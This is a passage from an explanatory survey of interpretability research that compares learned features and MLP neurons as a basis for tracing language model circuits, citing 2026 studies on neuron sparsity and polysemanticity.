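### Features or neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute and introduces the reconstruction errors, so some researchers have returned to the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, and they use gradient-based attribution to trace circuits through the neurons. Earlier evidence favoured learned features. In the very small model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 100 features to account for most of the performance on verb agreement,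 but about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This weakens one of the main reasons for replacing neurons with learned features. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a graph of how the model recalls a fact may be large even if each neuron in it is easy to interpret.
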